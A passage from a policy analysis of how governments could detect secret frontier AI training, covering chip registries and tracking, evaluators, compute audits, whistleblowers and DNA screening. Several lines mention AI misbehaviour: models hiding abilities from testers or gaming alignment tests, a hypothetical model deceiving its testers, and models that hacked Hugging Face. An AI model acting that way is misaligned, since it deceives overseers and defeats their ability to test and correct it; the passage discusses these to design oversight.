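Here g is the factor by which the world's total computing power grows each year. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow at roughly the same rate.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
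|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |

So the estimate of four years for new features to spread is reasonable if the chip boom continues, and optimistic if it slows.

But someone looking for a hidden run needs to know how many old chips still work, rather than their share of the total. Even if every chip sold from today had the new feature, between 33 million and 39 million of today's 40 million H100-equivalents would still be working in four years. The lower figure assumes that about 5% fail each year, which is CNAS's guess for A100s in intensive use, and the higher figure assumes 0.45%, the rate at which the supercomputing centre replaced its chips. The lower figure is about 1,000 times what a run of 10^26 operations needs.

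Owners also replace working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. If they scrapped every chip after six years, and secure counters took 18 months to four years to develop, the last chips without counters would disappear between mid-2034 and the end of 2036. Some owners would probably sell old chips instead of scrapping them, and the buyers might be the people a regulator most wanted to watch.

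Waiting increases the stock of chips without the feature, which at 2.5-fold annual growth would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in one year and 250 million in two. It makes sense to begin with a registry because it could start with chips already in use.

Firmware updates could add location checks to some existing chips, but R Street notes that not all export-controlled chips have the secure area that would hold the keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says H100s are probably not secure enough to stop owners from reinstalling older firmware, and that new chips might be necessary.

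The makers' market power may not last either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that governments could lose the ability to impose these features by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view, as other countries build chip factories and distributed training improves. If development and deployment started now and took five and a half to eight years, they would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034.

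### Chips outside the scheme

China has little reason to let the United States track Huawei's chips. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but the chips it shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone could complete four simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days. A U.S. tracking scheme would miss all of these chips. A treaty might include them if China trusted the verification hardware.

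Shavit leaves out consumer graphics cards because monitoring them would mean policing people's personal computers. These cards are also much less efficient for large-scale training. But contributors to INTELLECT-2 could use consumer cards for reinforcement learning, so some of the training that now makes models capable could escape the scheme. Together with old chips, consumer cards limit how small a run a regulator can reliably detect.

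How much tampering matters depends on who does it. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack software, and signed firmware can make that difficult. A better-funded group might measure a chip's power use to work out its secrets. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. A state could do more damage by inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

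Verification hardware needs to show evidence of tampering more than it needs to be unbreakable. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats them as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Inspectors still have to examine the chip, so seals work best when randomly selected chips are returned for inspection.

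### Privacy and the remote off-switch

A timed reply need not reveal anything about a customer's data. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the method protects privacy, and says the bill would let data centres without internet access use audits instead. R Street objects that adding a network connection to a chip's secure area, which exists to protect confidential work, could give attackers a way in. Software experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without weakening the chip, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. An interface that can only sign challenges would be less risky than one that accepts other commands, but any new code could contain mistakes.

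Beijing suspects that the risk is deliberate. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do.

Expiring licences make this suspicion much harder to answer, because the issuer can shut down another country's computing by refusing to renew them. A fault in the licensing system could have the same effect by accident. The Chip Security Act says it doesn't require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That makes the bill easier for foreign buyers to accept, but it also means finding a chip in the wrong country wouldn't stop it from working.

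Some designers would require a majority of several governments to approve licences. That would reduce any one country's power, though nobody has worked out the arrangement in detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes remote shutdown as politically speculative even where engineers could build it. Registries pose a milder version of the same danger, since an oppressive government could use one to find out who owns computing power and seize it.

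### When a few hundred chips are enough

Better algorithms weaken chip tracking just as they weaken cluster reporting. The table below assumes a complete registry and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip. It shows how many random inspections would give a 90% chance of detecting that enough chips were missing to train a model matching one that takes 10^26 operations today. The two later rows assume the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and the costs use CNAS's figure of $200 per inspection and exclude fixed costs.

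| | Chips needed for 90 days | Registered chips | Inspections every 90 days | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,500 | 40 million | 2,800 | $2.3 million |
| In two years, efficiency improving 3-fold a year | 3,600 | 250 million | 160,000 | $130 million |
| In two years, efficiency improving 6-fold a year | 900 | 250 million | 640,000 | $520 million |

The Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Inspections alone would cost more than that in the last row, because regulators would be looking for fewer missing chips in a larger stock.

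Timed replies would avoid most of this cost, since a server can check millions of chips automatically, but they would still produce the false alarms. If one chip in a thousand were silent for innocent reasons, 250,000 of the 250 million would be silent at any moment, while the regulator would be looking for 900 chips.

The number of possible suspects would also grow. If the five largest owners still held 71% of the chips, up to about 80,000 others could each have 900 H100-equivalents, compared with the 360 who could have enough for such a run today. None would need to smuggle or hide anything. A university or medium-sized company could register its chips, keep them in the declared building, pass every location check and train the model there.

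## What other kinds of oversight could take over?

A government can regulate the companies that build AI, test what their models can do, or protect the places where a dangerous model would cause damage. Rules for companies do little about developers the government hasn't heard of. Safeguards against a particular harm work no matter who built the model, but many dangers have no single place to put a safeguard.

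### Duties on companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then extend to how the company guards its algorithms, vets its staff and uses its own models. The paper compares this with banking, where products change constantly and a failure elsewhere in the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

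When a rule covers companies based on their spending, who is covered doesn't depend on whether an operation count includes a failed run that the developer restarted from a saved copy. It also doesn't depend on whether the law extends to a small model that a company trains using a better design that a regulated model discovered. Splitting a run across many sites doesn't help a company escape the rule either.

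Anthropic would meet the $1 billion threshold. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, mostly for research and development, so it passed $1 billion within about six weeks. But a run of 10^26 operations costs about $126 million on rented chips, so a company could pay for one every year, spend another $870 million on staff and experiments, and remain exempt.

Companies might also split their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators already treat companies under common control as one, as in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to that.

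Company duties also need a standard set outside the company. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that over the past two years the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. No law requires their safety practices to be adequate.

### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A capability trigger could work like this:

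1. The law names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. An agency chooses the tests and the score that counts as dangerous.
3. The developer or a licensed tester runs them during training, and again before anyone uses the model.
4. A score above the limit brings new duties, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of this kind in November 2026. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk was unacceptable (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter that Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing used for research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The US government already intervenes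 less formally. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using criteria it hasn't specified.

Tests work equally well on models that were trained on scattered hardware, trained cheaply or copied, because the tests don't depend on how the developer made the model. But nobody can test a model before it exists, which is one reason Heim and Koessler would use tests only after a simpler first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties.

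A low score may also mean that the testers didn't know how to bring out an ability, or that the model hid it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to game those tests.

Experts can disagree even when they have unusually good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a costly legal duty depended on that threshold, the company would probably challenge such a finding in court.

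Nobody would test a model that its developer keeps secret. Government institutes can download open-weight models or buy access to commercial ones, but only after release. A law could require every developer above a modest size to run a short public exam on its models and report the scores. Leaked questions would mostly inflate scores, which is tolerable in a first filter. A dishonest developer could still make its model fail on purpose, or never report the model.

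### Audits of computing records

Under Dean and Larsen's logging scheme, a company would sort its computing jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The totals would include experiments, data generation and idle chips, which a report on one training run leaves out.

Each report would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If the company has mislabelled a share x of that computing, the chance that the sample includes some of it is:

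- P = 1 − (1 − x)^30

With 10% mislabelled, P is about 96%. With 2%, it is only 45%, though a year of reports would almost certainly include some.

In Dean and Larsen's example, this category takes 4% of a company's computing. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. For a company that size, 4% would be 68,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Hiding one run there would mean mislabelling about half the category. A sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of the mislabelled work, but the auditor would still have to recognise that the description was false.

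They suggest that companies first put these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an audit has to establish both that the visible computing matches the declared split and that none is hidden elsewhere. The second task again requires finding chips. An auditor can compare the logs with invoices and power bills, but chips that another company rents on the developer's behalf might not appear in either.

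Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such audits, including plans that don't mention computing. Amodei, for example, wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help develop its successors. To enforce the waiting period, someone has to know that the model isn't running on an undeclared machine.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. By mid-October, a team from METR had started to receive this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).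 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

People inside a company can notice things that don't appear in its logs, such as a team that never explains what it is working on, but the public may not learn much from them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR had the right to say so.

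Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those staff. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

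Legislation could make the access permanent. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the company. It would also require a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient. Social ties would be harder to remove, because few people have the expertise for this work.

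### Whistleblowers and money trails

Whistleblower protection, which Anthropic's framework also includes, could expose a project that its developer never declared. If n people know about the project, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

- P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of exposing it within a year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have a 98% chance of exposure that year, but one with 20 people would have only a 33% chance. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and a government that imprisons leakers can make each person's chance of leaking very small. Rewards could raise it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

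SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only certain staff at developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started a training run that will pass that threshold. Employees of a company that reached frontier capabilities with less computing would have to rely on more general laws.

Financial intelligence agencies collect banks' reports of suspicious payments and look for connections between accounts. They might find one shell company paying four cloud providers, which would suggest that someone was splitting up a training run. But a bank sees only who paid whom and how much. An unknown company that spends $126 million on chips should attract attention, but in two years the same capability might cost $1.9 million to $7.5 million to train, and many ordinary businesses pay cloud bills of that size.

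### Chip-making tools and memory

Governments can also restrict the equipment and components used to make AI chips, such as lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Memory is a target because three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic regulation with strong controls on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

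Such controls limit how many chips a country can add, but they give a regulator no information about any particular training run. They take effect slowly because existing chips keep working, and they become less effective as other countries learn to make the equipment themselves.

Even strict controls would leave China enough chips for some large training runs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory. At Nvidia's late-2025 rate of sales, 1% would be about 118,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to complete three simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The controls would restrict how many models China can develop and run more than they would prevent any single one.

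### Safeguards where the harm happens

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus with a model's help may need to order DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They can do this whether the model came from Anthropic, a thief or an unknown start-up.

A customer can try to evade the screening of DNA orders by splitting an order among several companies, much as a developer might split a training run among cloud providers. They can also try to find a company that doesn't screen, buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, or use AI to redesign a sequence so it no longer resembles anything on the screening list. Screening therefore works best when it is mandatory and companies can compare orders.

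To defend against cyberattacks, developers can let software companies use a new model first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Users then need to install the fixes quickly, because an open-weight model can turn published fixes into attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with fixes for Firefox. Hospitals and factories with old equipment will often be too slow.

Some dangers don't involve a step that can be screened the way a DNA order can. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that its users will generally have little ability to detect it. Better screening and software repair also wouldn't stop a company from using a private model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

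### What each fallback survives

The four middle columns assume a developer that the government already knows about. The last column considers one that it doesn't.

| Fallback | Training scattered | Training cheap | Capability copied | Chips unlocated | Developer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company duties | Works | Big spenders only | Big spenders only | Works | Fails |
| Capability tests | Works | Works | Works | Works | Only after release |
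| Computing audits | Works | Works | Partly; small jobs are easy to miss | Fails | Fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Works | Works | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Whistleblower protection | Works | Weaker; fewer people know | Weaker; fewer people know | Works | Sometimes works |
| Financial intelligence | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly | Sometimes works |
| Controls on tools and memory | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly | Limits future chips only |
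| DNA screening and cyber defence | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works, for those harms |

Suppose in two years a company with 20 employees matches a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the company needs about 900 H100s for 90 days. It spends far too little for company duties to apply, and nobody tests its model or sends an auditor. Its bank sees a cloud bill of about $3.5 million at today's rental prices. The government's best chance of learning about the model is that an employee reports it. If nobody does, DNA screening and patched software may still prevent some of the harm.

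Suppose one of the largest developers finds that its newest model is deceiving the people who test it. DNA screening would not help, but evaluators inside the company could learn about the problem within days and, with legal backing, alert a regulator.

### Is it worth preparing for hidden developers?

One objection to all this preparation is that secret frontier development is rare. Nobody has publicly documented an unknown developer training a frontier model in secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier firms in the United States in 2025. The models that hacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies in the world. A government with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on known developers and ignore hypothetical ones.

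That is a good reason to start with known companies, but a weaker reason to ignore hidden ones, because a successful secret project would leave no public record and falling costs make such projects easier. Some preparations, such as protecting whistleblowers and writing better tests, are also cheap, while redesigning the world's AI chips would be expensive.

Leicht (2026) gives another reason to prepare in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI development soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. If nobody develops enforcement methods beforehand, policymakers will use flawed ones.

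Others would put resilience first, since open-weight models may be only months behind the frontier and no regulator can recall them. Faster vaccine production and better-protected power grids would also help against natural pandemics and ordinary criminals, so the money wouldn't be wasted if hidden developers never appeared. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous capabilities spread widely. But they expect the defences to rely partly on frontier models, so the companies that build those models would still need oversight.

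### Three sequences of policy

A government could put these measures in a different order, depending on which danger it considers most urgent. When it acts on the middle column would depend on signposts.

| Priority | Start now | Wait for a signpost | Prepare years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known companies | Spending-based duties, computing logs, legal access for evaluators | Lower the spending limit when a company below it matches last year's best model | More evaluators, reliable tests for loss of control, agreements with other countries |
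| Resilience | Mandatory DNA screening, early access to new models for software defenders | Restrict releases when a frontier model in testing can help with a biological weapon | Vaccine factories, replacements for old software |
| Hardware | A chip registry, controls on tools and memory, a lower compute threshold | Require on-chip verification when low-communication runs reach 1/250 of the largest frontier run | Tamper-resistant counters, a treaty that China would accept |

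Starting with known companies is the quickest option, because a regulator can name them today and some have already accepted evaluators or published computing figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the models they could copy would be less capable and there would be fewer good algorithms to steal.

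Federal legislation may take a while. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. States could require audits and evaluators sooner, but they can't run export controls.

The resilience measures and company rules would need mostly different staff, since resilience requires biologists and software engineers more than auditors. A government could reasonably start both now while funding research on verification hardware. The resilience measures also depend on some oversight of known companies, because only tests inside them can reveal a dangerous ability before the public has access to it. But construction of vaccine factories has to start before tests find such an ability, because open-weight models would probably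 gain it before the factories were finished.
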